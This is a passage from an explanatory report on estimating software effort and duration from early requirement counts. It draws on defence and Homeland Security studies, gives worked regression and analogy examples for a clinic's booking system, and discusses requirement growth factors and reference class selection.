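Short lists grow more than long ones here too, but only slightly. The final count is uncertain by a factor of about 2.2 either way, close to the 2.4 in the invented example, and the factor would be larger without the trimming. The slope is only about 5% flatter because defence projects vary so much in size.

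*Early Phase Software Cost and Schedule Estimation Models* (Rosa, Jones and colleagues, 2016) fitted a rule for estimating effort to 40 defence programmes twice, once with the estimated number of requirements at contract award and once with the final number. The slope was 0.59 with the early counts and 0.55 with the final ones, so the early counts did not flatten it, and the difference could easily be chance. For a programme of 1,000 requirements, the two rules give estimates within 2% of each other. The typical error was larger with early counts, at 64% of the average effort compared with 54%.

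Mixing early and final counts would therefore matter little for defence specifications, which hardly grow on average, but it would make the clinic's estimate badly wrong.

The work can grow even when the requirement count stays the same. In the institute's trimmed data, the median project ended with 42% more code than the developer had estimated and took 19% more hours. Across projects, the change in the requirement count had almost no correlation with the change in code (−0.07), and Russo and Wallshein found the same (0.03). A line such as "patients can book appointments online" still counts as one requirement even if it turns out to need twice the code. A rule fitted to actual effort allows for the average amount of this hidden growth, whether it uses early or final counts, because the growth is in the effort and not in the count.

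### What makes two early lists comparable

Two requirements lists can be incomplete in different ways. Past results apply to a new project when the old and new requirements were counted from the same kind of document, by the same rule and at the same stage, and when the projects' lists typically grow by similar amounts.

The supplier should compare the number of needs in the clinic's tender with the number in old tenders, not with the number in the specifications its developers wrote after winning those contracts, which are probably much longer.

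Inconsistent counting rules cause trouble even within one collection. The institute found a project whose requirements had apparently grown by 44,747%. The developer had first counted each change to the whole system as one requirement, but later seems to have counted individual changes to the software. Smaller inconsistencies are common. For *An Empirical Study of Requirements-to-Code Elaboration Factors*, the researchers had to standardise the lists before comparing them. They merged one project's three goals of adding, editing and deleting an entry into one, and split another project's single requirement for five kinds of report into five. Such adjustments can easily turn an early list of twelve lines into eight or twenty, even though nobody has learned anything new about the system.

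The rule should also keep what the software does separate from how well it must do it. Malik and Boehm's 2011 paper reports that quality-of-service goals expand very differently from functional goals, so "the system must be fast" shouldn't count the same as "patients can book appointments online".

The stage at which a requirements list was written matters because lists become more complete as people work on them. A tender list from a client's first meeting may have the same heading and format as one written after a month of workshops, so a reader can distinguish them only by the date and stage in the record.

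Typical growth is the hardest to judge, since nobody knows how much the new list of requirements will grow. But it is enough that nothing known in advance suggests the list will grow more or less than the old ones did. For example, a client that has already replaced one booking system probably knows more of what it needs, so its list would probably grow less.

### Using a growth factor instead

A supplier that has no early counts can fit a rule on final sizes, then multiply the clinic's early count by a growth factor, the ratio of final to early size in past projects. In its 2009 cost guide, quoted by Russo and Wallshein, GAO called it best practice to adjust the size for expected growth before analysing the uncertainty.

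The right growth factor depends on whether the estimate is for one component or for many. In Russo and Wallshein's example, a component has an estimated 200 lines of new code. They apply the mean growth of 126% and get about 450 lines, while the median growth of 37% would give 274. The median is the better guide for one typical component. For the total across many components, the median is too low, but the mean of the percentages can be far too high because small components with very large percentage growth raise it. In their data, the new code of all 129 components together grew by 45%.

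Ross (2011), in *A Probabilistic Method for Predicting Software Code Growth*, made the factor depend on how far the project has got. Among 56 defence records, the median growth factor for new code was 1.20 and the mean was 1.75, and about one project in ten ended with more than 3.7 times the new code in the estimate. Ross treats these as the factors at the very start of development, and shrinks them as the work proceeds:

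adjusted factor = 1 + (starting factor − 1) × e^(−3.466 × t)

Here t is the share of the development process already complete. The amount by which the factor exceeds 1 halves with every fifth of the process, so the mean factor of 1.75 falls to about 1.38 at t = 0.2 and 1.19 at t = 0.4. An estimator with a half-mature specification can therefore use a smaller factor, which is not possible with a rule fitted on early lists. However, Ross took the rate of shrinking from an older, general curve of how uncertainty falls during a project and did not measure it on the 56 records. Ross also removed three records with extreme growth or shrinkage, and acknowledges that this may make the model optimistic.

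A growth factor has to match the new project in the same ways as an early list must. One that Ross derived from lines of code, for example, doesn't apply to a count of requirements. The estimator also has to include the factor's own uncertainty, or the estimate will look much more certain than it is. In the invented example, the rule fitted on final sizes has a range of 2.2 either way, but including the uncertainty in the growth brings the range back to 3.3.

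A single factor also doesn't account for the difference between short and long lists. The student projects grew by a factor of 1.76 overall. For the six shortest lists, that factor predicts 33 requirements, but the teams delivered 56. For the six longest, it predicts 109, but they delivered 64. A line like the Software Engineering Institute's, in which growth depends on the length of the list, avoids most of this error.

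The growth factor is the better choice when the supplier has many records of final size and effort but few projects with both an early and a final count. Calculating growth requires only those two counts per project and no timesheets, so the supplier could get a rough factor from old tenders and finished systems in a few days, then use it with a rule from a much larger collection. The growth factor is also better when the new list is clearly more or less mature than the old ones, or when the contract limits additions. If the supplier has enough comparable early lists of its own, it would do better to fit the rule on those, which avoids errors from estimating growth.

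## Estimating effort and duration from an early requirement count

A supplier fitting an estimating rule to early requirement lists has to decide what to count and how to convert the count into hours or months. Most of the published evidence on both comes from US government software, because agencies have to write a series of documents before building can start. The requirement lists in those documents become longer and more detailed as the programme goes on.

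### What an estimator can count at each stage

At the US Department of Homeland Security, the series begins with a mission needs statement. Rosa and Jardine (2023) explain in *A Novel Approach to Early Phase Agile Software Estimating and Sizing* that it lists capability gaps, which are things the department needs to do but can't, such as attaching documents to policies or claims. The next document, the concept of operations, lists the capabilities that would close those gaps, such as producing monthly financial statements. A release roadmap then divides the work into epics, large pieces that the developers later break down into stories. A story is one thing that a user wants to do, such as moving an appointment.

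Defence contracts have a more detailed list of requirements by the time officials choose a bidder. *Software Effort Estimation Models for Contract Proposal Evaluation* (Rosa and Wallshein, 2017) uses the number of "shall" statements, such as "the system shall record each cancellation", in the software requirements specification and a companion document on interfaces.

The measures agile teams prefer tend to be available too late for a first estimate. Rosa and colleagues cite a survey of 60 agile practitioners, 61% of whom preferred story points, a team's own rating of how big each story is. Only eight of them estimated at the bidding stage or earlier, and seven of those relied on expert judgement.

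Simple function points are a shortcut to the function points that ISBSG collects. A full count rates the complexity of each feature, while a simple count needs only the number of elementary processes (the smallest complete things a user can do, such as cancelling a booking) and the number of files (the groups of data that the system keeps). Each process scores 4.6 points and each file 7. If the clinic's online booking has eight processes and three files, for appointments, doctors and patients, it scores about 58 points. The US National Security Agency has used simple function points since 2011, according to Seaver in *Joint Agile Software Innovation (JASI) Cost IPT*. An estimator still has to identify the eight processes, though, and the clinic's list has only one line for all of them.

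*Let's Go Agile* (Rosa, Jardine and colleagues, 2022) compared several of these measures on 18 finished agile projects, 15 of them for Homeland Security. A certified specialist counted the function points. Across projects, the hours per full function point varied by 46% of their average, and the hours per simple function point by 47%. The hours per functional requirement, which takes much less work to count, also varied by 47%. In this small sample, counting full function points instead of requirements made the hours per unit only slightly more consistent.

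Combining the two Homeland Security studies gives a rough idea of how much work each unit represents:

| What to count | Where to find it | When it is available | Median hours per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gaps | Mission needs statement | When the agency identifies a need | 26,310 |
| Capabilities | Concept of operations | While it chooses a solution | 5,696 |
| Epics | Release roadmap | Before it approves development | 1,789 |
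| Functional requirements | Requirements traceability matrix | Before design | 494 |
| Simple function points | Requirements traceability matrix | Before design | 71 |
| Stories and story points | Product backlog | After design | Not reported |

An estimator can't safely apply these figures to another organisation, even if both measure size in requirements. Rosa and Wallshein found an average of 146 hours per requirement for business systems in defence, less than a third of the 494 in the table. The Homeland Security hours include programme management, training, help desk and maintenance, while the defence hours cover only software engineering. The Homeland Security requirements may also be broader.

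The same backlog can also give very different counts. Rosa and colleagues show an example with eight finished items that total 24 story points. Five of the items are stories, and three of those describe something the software does for its users. An estimator who multiplies the wrong count by an hours-per-unit figure can be off by a factor of eight.

### From a count to an estimate

Multiplying the requirement count by the average hours per requirement assumes that twice as many requirements take twice the work. Log-linear regression, which fits a straight line between logarithms as in the previous section, does not make this assumption.

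Suppose that the supplier can find early counts for only five of its nine booking systems:

| Early count | Actual hours |
|---|---|
| 6 | 3,000 |
| 8 | 6,000 |
| 12 | 5,000 |
| 15 | 9,000 |
| 24 | 10,000 |

The estimator takes the natural logarithm of every number and calls the logged counts x and the logged hours y. The slope is the sum of (x − average x) × (y − average y), divided by the sum of (x − average x)². Here it is 0.79. The line passes through the two averages, which gives:

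ln(hours) = 6.77 + 0.79 × ln(count)

Undoing the logarithms gives a power rule, hours = 868 × count^0.79. For the clinic's twelve needs, the estimate is about 6,200 hours. Doubling the count multiplies the estimated hours by about 1.7.

Logarithms suit this kind of data because errors in software estimates tend to grow in proportion to project size. A 3,000-hour project could easily overrun by 1,000 hours, but the same overrun on a 100,000-hour project would be remarkably small. Without logarithms, the few largest projects would almost entirely determine the fitted line. Madachy and colleagues found that, for their 36 agile defence projects, the errors around the logarithmic line roughly followed a bell curve, while those around an ordinary straight line did not.

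Two statistics describe how well the line fits. The standard error is the typical distance of a past project from the line on the logarithmic scale. For the five booking systems it is 0.26, which corresponds to a factor of 1.3 above or below the line. The explained variance, R², is the share of the squared error that is removed by estimating from the requirement count instead of the plain average. Here it is 78%.

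The rule estimates the median, so a project has an even chance of taking more hours than estimated. The mean is higher, because projects can overrun by more than they can underrun. If the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the mean is e^(s²/2) times the median, where s is the standard error. With a standard error of 0.73, as in one of the defence equations below, the mean is 30% higher than the median. An office that adds up estimates for many projects should use the mean.

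An estimator can include other facts in the same way. A number such as team size becomes another term with its own exponent. A category such as the type of software becomes a multiplier that applies only to projects of that type.

### How much of the effort the count explains

Rosa and Wallshein fitted three equations to 196 defence projects that finished between 2005 and 2016, using the requirement count and staffing from the start of each contract and the hours from the end:

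effort = 1,379 × requirements^0.59

effort = 1,376 × requirements^0.37 × peak staff^0.52

effort = 244 × requirements^0.48 × peak staff^0.49 × type^1.15

The count alone explains 45% of the variance in effort. Adding the developer's planned peak staff raises this to 63%, and adding the type of software raises it to 83%. The average relative error falls from 101% to 41%.

The researchers sorted the projects into four types. Support software includes training and testing tools. Automated information systems handle business records, and the clinic's booking system would be one. Engineering software covers simulation and the control of industrial processes, and real-time software runs equipment such as radios and vehicles. On average, a requirement took 35 hours in support software and 331 hours in real-time software, so the type affects the estimate more than most differences in the number of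 requirements do.

The 2017 equation includes type as a number from 1 for support to 4 for real-time, raised to a power. This forces the gaps between the types to follow a pattern that comes only from the numbering. The work on 36 agile projects, which Rosa, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Effort and Schedule Estimation Models for Agile Processes*, also published in a journal, gives each type its own multiplier instead. With the requirement count and the type as inputs, the equation in Madachy and colleagues' version is:

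effort = 201 × requirements^0.72 × (1 for support, 3.0 for business, 3.6 for engineering, 5.1 for real-time)

The exponents in all of these equations are below 1, so they predict that doubling the number of requirements less than doubles the hours. This is partly due to the flattening caused by noisy early counts, and seems partly due to longer lists dividing the work into smaller pieces. In the 2017 data, non-agile projects with up to 100 requirements averaged 466 hours per requirement, compared with 131 for those with more than 500.

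Madachy and colleagues fitted equations for both effort and duration, so the two are easy to compare. The ranges below are given as factors. Multiplying and dividing an estimate by its factor gives limits that should contain about 95% of projects, based on their rule of two standard errors. The top row, calculated from the total variation in their data, gives the range when every project gets the same average estimate.

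| What the estimator knows | Effort: variance explained | Effort: range | Duration: variance explained | Duration: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the average project | 0% | × or ÷ 11 | 0% | × or ÷ 3.5 |
| Requirement count | 64% | × or ÷ 4.3 | 23% | × or ÷ 3.1 |
| Count and type | 80% | × or ÷ 3.1 | 69% | × or ÷ 2.1 |
| Count, type and peak staff | 89% | × or ÷ 2.3 | 75% | × or ÷ 2.0 |

An equation usually fits the projects that produced it better than it fits new ones. To allow for this, Madachy and colleagues removed each project in turn, refitted the equation on the other 35 and estimated the one they had left out. The explained variance for effort with all three inputs fell only from 89% to 85%. For duration it fell from 75% to 63%, and when duration was estimated from the requirement count alone, it fell from 23% to 15%.

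Peak staff improves the fit but is a doubtful input, because developers plan the size of the team after estimating the work. The equation's result therefore partly reflects the developer's own estimate. If officials use the equation to check a low bid, a bidder who proposes half as many people also lowers the official estimate by 27%. Peak staff is unknown when an agency sets its first budget, before anyone has bid.

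### Why duration depends so much on the type of software

The requirement count explains less than a quarter of the variance in duration because managers give larger projects more people. In the 36 projects, a list ten times as long went with 4.5 times the hours but only 1.6 times the months:

duration = 6.84 × requirements^0.20

An estimator using this equation would do only slightly better than one who gave every project the same average duration. Adding the type of software changes this:

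duration = 1.64 × requirements^0.27 × (1 for support, 2.1 for business, 2.9 for engineering, 4.0 for real-time)

For 230 requirements, the first equation gives about 20 months for any type of software. The second gives 7 months for a support tool, 15 for a business system, 21 for engineering software and 29 for real-time software.

Type and count together explain 69% of the variance in duration, more than the sum of what each explains alone. The published statistics imply that type alone would explain about 34%, and the count alone explains 23%, for a total of 57%. The combined figure is higher apparently because the slower types in this sample tended to have shorter requirement lists. An estimator looking only at the count sees some projects with short lists that took a long time, and concludes that length hardly matters.

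Real-time software may take longer to develop because it has to wait for other work. In the 40 defence programmes from the previous section, Rosa and colleagues found a median duration of 39 months for weapons and other defence systems and 21 months for information systems. They attribute the difference to hardware design and to the schedule for fitting the software into an aircraft or missile. A higher requirement count does not delay delivery of the aircraft.

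A rule fitted to the same 40 programmes estimates duration from effort, months = (estimated person-months)^0.53, with a reported R² of 94%. That R² isn't comparable with the others because the rule has no constant. For such a fit, R² measures variation from zero rather than from the average, so almost any sensible rule would score highly. The correlation between estimated effort and actual duration in these programmes was only 0.2. For 300 person-months the rule gives 20 months, with no allowance for type.

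None of these equations suits the clinic. The equation that includes type gives about 7 months for twelve requirements in a business system, while the supplier's nine similar projects took a median of 12 months. It counts "patients can book appointments online" as one "shall" statement, although that requirement covers about eight. The 36 projects also came from contracts worth more than $50 million.

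### A worked example: the Radar Display Manager

Madachy and colleagues illustrate their equations with software for managing a radar display. It has 207 functional requirements and 23 interface requirements, so the count is 230. The planned peak staff is 16, and the software is real-time. The full effort equation is:

effort = 173.2 × requirements^0.539 × peak staff^0.463 × (1 for support, 2.3 for business, 3.7 for engineering, 3.9 for real-time)

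For this project it gives 173.2 × 18.75 × 3.6 × 3.9, or 45,595 hours. The duration equation with the same inputs is:

duration = 1.74 × requirements^0.345 × peak staff^−0.189 × (1 for support, 2.3 for business, 3.0 for engineering, 4.5 for real-time)

This gives 1.74 × 6.53 × 0.59 × 4.5, or 30 months. The negative exponent means that having more people goes with a slightly shorter project. Planning for 32 people instead of 16 shortens the estimated duration by 12% and raises the estimated hours by 38%.

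The two results are consistent. Together they imply 1,520 hours a month, or an average of ten full-time people at the 152 hours per person-month that Rosa and colleagues use for defence projects. That is reasonable for a team that peaks at 16.

To get a range, the estimator adds and subtracts two standard errors on the logarithmic scale. The standard error for effort is 0.42, and e^(2 × 0.42) is about 2.3, so the range is 45,595 divided and multiplied by 2.3. Doing the same with each set of inputs gives:

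| Inputs | Effort | Range | Duration | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 230 requirements | 34,500 hours | 8,100 to 148,000 | 20 months | 7 to 63 |
| 230 requirements, real-time | 50,900 hours | 16,300 to 158,000 | 29 months | 14 to 60 |
| 230 requirements, real-time, 16 staff | 45,595 hours | 20,000 to 106,000 | 30 months | 15 to 59 |

A range of 7 to 63 months is too wide to be useful for almost any decision. Knowing that the software is real-time rules out the shortest durations, which an optimistic client might otherwise expect. Adding staffing information barely narrows the range further, so an official who has no bids yet loses little by leaving it out.

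Rosa and Wallshein's equation gives about 64,000 hours for the same inputs, 40% more. Most of their 196 projects were not agile, and the agile ones took fewer hours per requirement, which may explain some of the difference. The higher estimate is still well within the range.

### Why the correct range is wider

The rule of two standard errors allows for the scatter of projects around the line, but assumes that the line itself is exactly right. In fact the constants come from a limited number of projects, and another 36 would have given slightly different ones. The standard error is also an estimate. A correct 95% range for a new project is:

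ln(estimate) ± t × s × √(1 + h)

Here s is the standard error, and h allows for the uncertainty in the line. The average of h over the past projects is the number of fitted constants divided by the number of projects, and h is larger for a new project that is unusually large or small. The multiplier t, from a standard table, allows for the uncertainty in s. It is close to 2 when there are many more projects than constants and much larger when there are only a few more.

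The full equations for the radar display have six constants and were fitted to 36 projects, so h is about 0.17 for an ordinary project and t is 2.04. With these values, the effort range widens from 20,000–106,000 hours to about 18,000–115,000 hours, and the duration range widens from 15–59 months to about 14–63 months.

The correction matters far more to a small supplier. With five booking systems and two constants, t is 3.18. The rule of two standard errors gives a range of 3,700 to 10,500 hours for the clinic's system, while the correct formula gives 2,500 to 15,500. A supplier that relied on the first range would greatly underestimate the uncertainty in its estimate.

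### Estimating from the earliest documents

An agency with nothing but a mission needs statement can't count "shall" statements. Rosa and Jardine fitted equations for that situation to 20 agile business systems, 17 from Homeland Security and three from the Defense Department, which 14 companies delivered between 2014 and 2022. The duration equations for capabilities and epics include a multiplier of 2.4 for a new system as opposed to an enhancement:

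| Count | Effort in hours | Variance explained | Duration in months | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gaps | 26,368 × gaps^0.95 | 75% | 12.1 × gaps^0.43 | 80% |
| Capabilities | 1,170 × capabilities^1.71 | 93% | 2.45 × capabilities^0.51 (× 2.4 if new) | 82% |
| Epics | 711 × epics^1.22 | 82% | 2.07 × epics^0.36 (× 2.4 if new) | 80% |

These fits are surprisingly good. A count of about ten capabilities explains more of the variance in effort than a count of hundreds of "shall" statements combined with staff and type. Part of the reason is that all 20 projects are business systems, so differences in type don't obscure the relationship. Rosa and Jardine also point out that a single team did all the counting.

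The equations may not agree with each other. The median counts per project were 5 gaps, 10 capabilities and 35 epics. Five gaps give an estimate of about 122,000 hours, ten capabilities about 60,000 and 35 epics about 53,000. These estimates may differ because the project with the median number of gaps may not be the one with the median number of capabilities, and the gap equation uses only 15 of the 20 projects. The gap estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly 39,000 to 381,000 hours by the rule of two standard errors. Even so, an agency that followed one programme from its first document to its second could see the estimate halve although the work had not changed.

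Rosa and Jardine counted only epics with at least one product backlog item marked as done, so theirs are not early counts. An estimator with a new release roadmap can't count this way, because nothing is done yet. Their count includes epics that the team added later and leaves out those it planned but never started. If a roadmap lists 30 epics and the team eventually completes 35, the equation will give an estimate 17% too low. Rosa and Jardine say that epics change little over a project, but they don't report how much. Madachy, Rosa and Clark (2022), in a presentation on the 36 defence projects, list epics among the measures that developers often report only after the contract award.

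The gaps and capabilities come from documents that exist early, but Rosa and Jardine warn that the count is reliable only if those documents are mature or final. A count from the first draft of a concept of operations may therefore differ from the counts the equation is based on.

The exponent for capabilities is also much higher than in the other studies. Twice as many capabilities take 3.3 times the hours, whereas twice as many "shall" statements took about 1.5 times the hours in the 196 projects. Capabilities may be broader in larger programmes, but with only 20 projects, a few large ones could also account for much of the high exponent. Rosa and Jardine acknowledge that their equations may be overfitted, meaning that they partly describe peculiarities of these 20 projects.

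The published tables disagree in a few places. The slides give 20 projects for the equation that estimates duration from capabilities, but the paper's analysis of variance adds up to 15. The leave-one-out figure for the same equation is 76% in one table and 80% in another. The largest number of capabilities is 50 in the summary of the data and 40 in the stated limits of the equations. Rosa and Jardine rank the three measures for effort by average relative error. The same method would put the gaps first for duration, with an error of 16%, compared with 24% for each of the others, but Rosa and Jardine put capabilities first.

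The equation for gaps is probably the most useful of the three, since an agency at that stage has little other information on which to base an estimate. Its estimate is accurate enough to distinguish a programme of 50,000 hours from one of 500,000, but not to set a budget.

### Estimating from use cases and from the first phase of work

Teams that describe requirements as use cases, step-by-step accounts of how someone uses the system, can count use case points. *On the Value of Project Productivity for Early Effort Estimation* (Azzeh, Nassif and colleagues, 2022) explains the calculation. Each use case scores 5, 10 or 15 points, depending on how many exchanges it involves, and each kind of user scores from 1 to 3. The estimator adds up these scores and multiplies the total by two adjustment factors, one for technical difficulty and one for the team and its circumstances.

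If the clinic's online booking has five simple use cases, three average ones and three kinds of user at 3 points each, the total is 25 + 30 + 9, or 64 points. With both factors at 1, the total stays at 64. Karner, who proposed the method in 1993, suggested 20 hours per point, which gives 1,280 hours.

Azzeh and colleagues found that hours per point ranged from 14 to 33 across 45 industrial projects, so the clinic's 64 points could take anywhere from about 900 to 2,100 hours. They compared the fixed 20 hours per point with figures learned from past projects, estimating each project from the others in its collection. The most successful method took the hours per point from the past project with the most similar team and circumstances, then moved that figure towards the average of all the projects. Kahneman and Tversky proposed the same correction for intuitive estimates.

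| Projects | Average miss with 20 hours per point | With the average or median of past projects | With the most similar project, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 industrial | 6,121 hours | 4,943 hours | 2,336 hours |
| 14 from companies and students | 639 hours | 481 hours | 388 hours |
| 65 student | 329 hours | 377 hours | 320 hours |

Past records helped a good deal in industry but hardly at all for the student projects, which happened to average 20.8 hours per point. The industrial result depends heavily on a few very large projects, since the median project took 3,248 hours and the largest took 224,890. Use cases also take work to write, so the method can't be used as early as a count of lines in a tender.

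A team that has already started a project can estimate its total effort from the effort spent so far, without estimating size. If planning and requirements analysis usually take a quarter of a project's effort, and they have taken 40 person-months, the whole project should take 160 person-months.

Tsunoda, Kamei and colleagues tested this on 118 ISBSG projects in *Revisiting Software Development Effort Estimation Based on Early Phase Development Activities*. Planning and analysis took a median of 21% of the effort, but the middle half ranged from 13% to 29%. At those shares, the 40 person-months of planning and analysis could mean a total of anywhere from 136 to 301 person-months.

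The method still did better than function points. Tsunoda and colleagues measured each error as a percentage of the actual effort or the estimate, whichever was smaller, so that overestimates and underestimates count equally. The median error was 104% with function points alone, 59% with the effort of the early phases alone and 39% with both. When they added platform, language and type of development to the function point equation, the advantage of early effort alone shrank, and the difference in median error was no longer statistically significant.

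Some of this accuracy comes from the early hours being part of the total that the equation estimates. Some may also come from companies logging design work as analysis, since only four of the 172 projects with reliable data had any design effort recorded separately.

The clinic's supplier can't use this method for its original bid unless it has already done the analysis at its own expense, but it could use the method to revise the estimate a month or two into the contract. The analysis would then have to be as thorough as in the supplier's past projects. If the team rushed the analysis and spent two person-months on it instead of four, the estimate would fall by half, while the remaining work would probably increase.

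## Choosing which past projects are similar enough

Until now the clinic's supplier has treated its nine booking systems as one group. Suppose that four of them were for health-care clients, and that five were for clients with a single site. The clinic belongs to both groups, which give very different durations:

| Past projects | Durations in months | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 7, 8, 9, 11, 12, 13, 16, 19, 27 | 12 |
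| Health-care clients | 13, 16, 19, 27 | 17.5 |
| Single-site clients | 7, 8, 9, 11, 13 | 9 |

All four health-care projects took more than a year, but only one of the five single-site projects did. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. An event can belong to many classes, and its probability depends on how we classify it.

Awati (2010), in *The reference class problem and its implications for project management*, argues that the problem is fatal to reference class forecasting. Molecules of a gas are interchangeable, so a physicist can treat them as one class, but every project is unique, and nobody knows in advance which differences will matter. Awati would keep records of past projects to avoid repeating mistakes, but would not calculate probabilities from them.

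An organisation can test whether a project feature matters. The supplier can hide each of the nine projects in turn, estimate its duration from the median of the others in its group, and record the error. If all nine form one group, the average error is 4.9 months. Splitting them by sector reduces it to 3.8 months, and splitting them by number of sites reduces it to 4.1. Both features seem to help, but nine projects are far too few to show which is better.

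With more data, you can test a choice of similar projects by comparing the whole distribution of forecasts with the actual results. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) describes a method that picks a separate peer group for each company, favouring groups whose forecast distributions best match the actual ones. Few software organisations have enough projects for this kind of test.

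The supplier does not have to choose between the two groups. They give different estimates mainly because most of its health-care clients had several sites and most of its single-site clients were outside health care. Only the 13-month project was for a single-site health-care client. A log-linear rule with a multiplier for each feature can use all nine records. It gives 8.5 months for a single-site client outside health care, and multiplies that by 1.6 for health care and by 1.5 for several sites. The clinic has only one site, so its estimate is about 14 months. The 95% range is wide, roughly 7 to 26 months, because the rule estimates three constants from nine projects.

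### How narrow the class should be

Each extra condition makes the remaining projects more alike and leaves fewer of them. Suppose a larger supplier has 40 past business systems, four of which closely resemble the new one. Spread here is the standard deviation of the logarithm of duration, and the estimate is the average on that scale:

| Past projects used | Number | Spread | Typical error of the estimate | 95% range |
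|---|---|---|---|---|
| All business systems | 40 | 0.45 | × or ÷ 1.6 | × or ÷ 2.5 |
| Closely similar ones | 4 | 0.30 | × or ÷ 1.4 | × or ÷ 2.9 |

The typical error is spread × √(1 + 1/number of projects), so using a small class reduces accuracy only a little. With these spreads, even one closely similar project would give a better estimate than the average of all 40. The four similar projects give the supplier a better estimate than all 40 but a wider 95% range, because four projects are too few to measure their spread well.

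A condition that barely reduces the spread isn't worth the projects it excludes. If the similar projects had a spread of 0.40, the supplier would need at least four of them to get a better estimate than from the full 40. In the defence data, the type of software was well worth using because it explained much of the variation in duration. Conditions such as the client's region or the project manager's seniority might not be worth using.

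### Estimation by analogy

Instead of dividing projects into classes, an estimator can rank them by how closely they resemble the new one and use the nearest few. Software managers had long done this informally. Shepperd and Schofield (1997), in *Estimating software project effort using analogies*, turned it into a calculation and automated it in a tool called ANGEL. Schofield (1998), in *An Empirical Investigation into Software Effort Estimation by Analogy*, sets out the steps, which the clinic's supplier can apply to the five booking systems with known early counts:

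| Project | Needs in the tender | Outside systems to connect | Sector | Actual hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | Other | 3,000 |
| B | 8 | 2 | Health | 6,000 |
| C | 12 | 0 | Other | 5,000 |
| D | 15 | 4 | Health | 9,000 |
| E | 24 | 1 | Other | 10,000 |
| Clinic | 12 | 2 | Health | ? |

1. Choose features that are known when the estimate is due. All three here come from the tender. The number of lines of code would not qualify.
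2. Put the features on the same scale by dividing each difference by that feature's range. The longest list has 18 more needs than the shortest, so a difference of four needs counts as 4 ÷ 18, or 0.22. For a category such as sector, the difference is 0 if the projects match and 1 if they don't.
3. Calculate each project's distance from the new one by squaring the scaled differences, adding them and taking the square root.
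4. Take the nearest one, two or three projects.
5. Average their actual hours.

| Project | Difference in needs | Difference in connections | Difference in sector | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.17 |
| B | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| C | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.12 |
| D | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.53 |
| E | 0.67 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.23 |

B and D are the nearest projects, and they average 7,500 hours. ANGEL also offered three other methods. Using only the nearest project gives 6,000 hours, counting the nearest twice and the next once gives 7,000, and averaging the nearest three gives about 6,700. The rule fitted only to the early counts gave 6,200.

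These results depend on the scaling, which counts a difference in sector as much as the gap between the shortest and longest lists. If the supplier left sector out, C would replace D as the second nearest project, and the two-project estimate would fall to 5,500 hours. If the supplier, still ignoring sector, then added a hospital system with 114 needs to its files, the range of needs would grow from 18 to 108, and every scaled difference in needs would shrink to a sixth of its former value. E would become the second nearest project, although its list is twice as long as the clinic's, and the estimate would rise to 8,000 hours. The hospital system changes the estimate even though it is not similar to the clinic's project. Schofield pointed out this effect, which is a good reason to look at the chosen projects before accepting the average.

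The nearest projects may also be larger or smaller than the new one. A simple adjustment scales their hours by the number of needs listed. For a new project with twelve needs, B's 6,000 hours for eight needs become 9,000, D's 9,000 hours for fifteen become 7,200, and the average is 8,100. Shepperd's 2025 retrospective, *Estimating software project effort using analogies*, which has the same title as the 1997 paper, cites a later comparison in which simple linear adjustments tended to work better than more sophisticated ones.

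Some early information is only available as text. *OSS effort estimation using software features similarity and developer activity-based metrics* (2021) describes a method that compares a planned program's written description with those of existing open-source programs, then averages the efforts of the most similar ones, giving the closest more weight. It worked best when it used the two most similar programs. A tender could serve as the description, so the method suits an early estimate. However, the efforts it averages are estimates calculated from developers' recorded activity, and any errors in them would carry over to the new project's estimate.

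### Choosing features and weights

ANGEL can find the best set of features by running the same hide-one-project test on every combination and keeping the one with the lowest MMRE. Three features have seven possible combinations, ten have 1,023 and twenty have over a million. With data from twenty past projects, Schofield's 1998 computer took five seconds to search the combinations of five features and 45 hours to search those of twenty features.

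Computers are much faster now, but in an extensive search some combinations still do well by luck. With seven sets of features and four ways of averaging, the clinic's supplier would have 28 versions to test on five projects. *Why Software Effort Estimation Needs SBSE* (2018) lists two ways of selecting past projects, eight of weighting features, three of grouping numbers into bands and six of measuring similarity, plus the usual choice of one to five neighbours. Combining them freely gives 1,440 versions. The one with the lowest error on a small file is unlikely to do as well on the next project.

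### How well analogy has done in tests

Shepperd and Schofield compared ANGEL, which estimates by analogy, with stepwise regression on 275 projects in nine industrial data sets. Stepwise regression adds inputs to an equation for as long as they improve the fit. ANGEL did at least as well on every data set.

The comparison was not quite even, though. Schofield's thesis, which uses about 250 projects in eight data sets, explains that ANGEL estimated each project from the others but had picked its features by minimising MMRE on those same projects. The regression also had an advantage, because each project had helped to fit the equation that estimated it. Schofield assumed that the two advantages roughly cancelled out but did not measure either. Shepperd now acknowledges that he and Schofield had a preferred outcome, which may have influenced them subconsciously, and that they reported the best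 results without showing how much the results varied. They also relied on MMRE, which can favour methods that estimate low.

Later comparisons are less one-sided. Shepperd summarises two systematic reviews. In the first, nine papers favoured analogy, seven favoured regression and four found no clear difference. In the second, analogy did better in 36 comparisons and regression in four, but this review counted each data set in a study separately, so a few large studies could have contributed many of the 36. Analogy seems to be a reasonable competitor to regression, with the advantage that the estimator can show a client which past projects the figure came from.

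In their 1997 study, Shepperd and Schofield also tested how many past projects the method needs. They added projects to two of the data sets a few at a time and found that accuracy began to stabilize at about ten projects. They added them in random order because the records had no completion dates, so the test does not show how well old projects predict newer ones.

More recent work gives each feature its own weight instead of just including or excluding it. A typical example is Chintada and Cheera's *Enhancing Analogy-Based Software Effort Estimation with Firefly Algorithm Optimization*. The firefly algorithm starts with many random sets of weights and repeatedly moves the worse sets towards the better ones. Chintada and Cheera held out a third of the projects in each of six old public files for testing. Weighting reduced the average error from 1,938 to 1,284 hours on the Desharnais file.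 On the China file, by far the largest, the average error only fell from 2,347 to 2,332 hours.

The size of the improvement is also doubtful because some of the published figures cannot be right. For COCOMO81, a file of 64 projects, the average miss after weighting is reported as 62 and the root mean square error as 1,906. With 64 projects or fewer, the root mean square error can be at most eight times the average miss, or about 500 here.

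Even reliable figures from this kind of test would not show that the method works on early estimates. Chintada and Cheera did not test it in time order and treated every field except effort as a possible input, including the final duration in the China file. An organisation with its own early lists would have to repeat the test on them.

### Similarity in reference class forecasting

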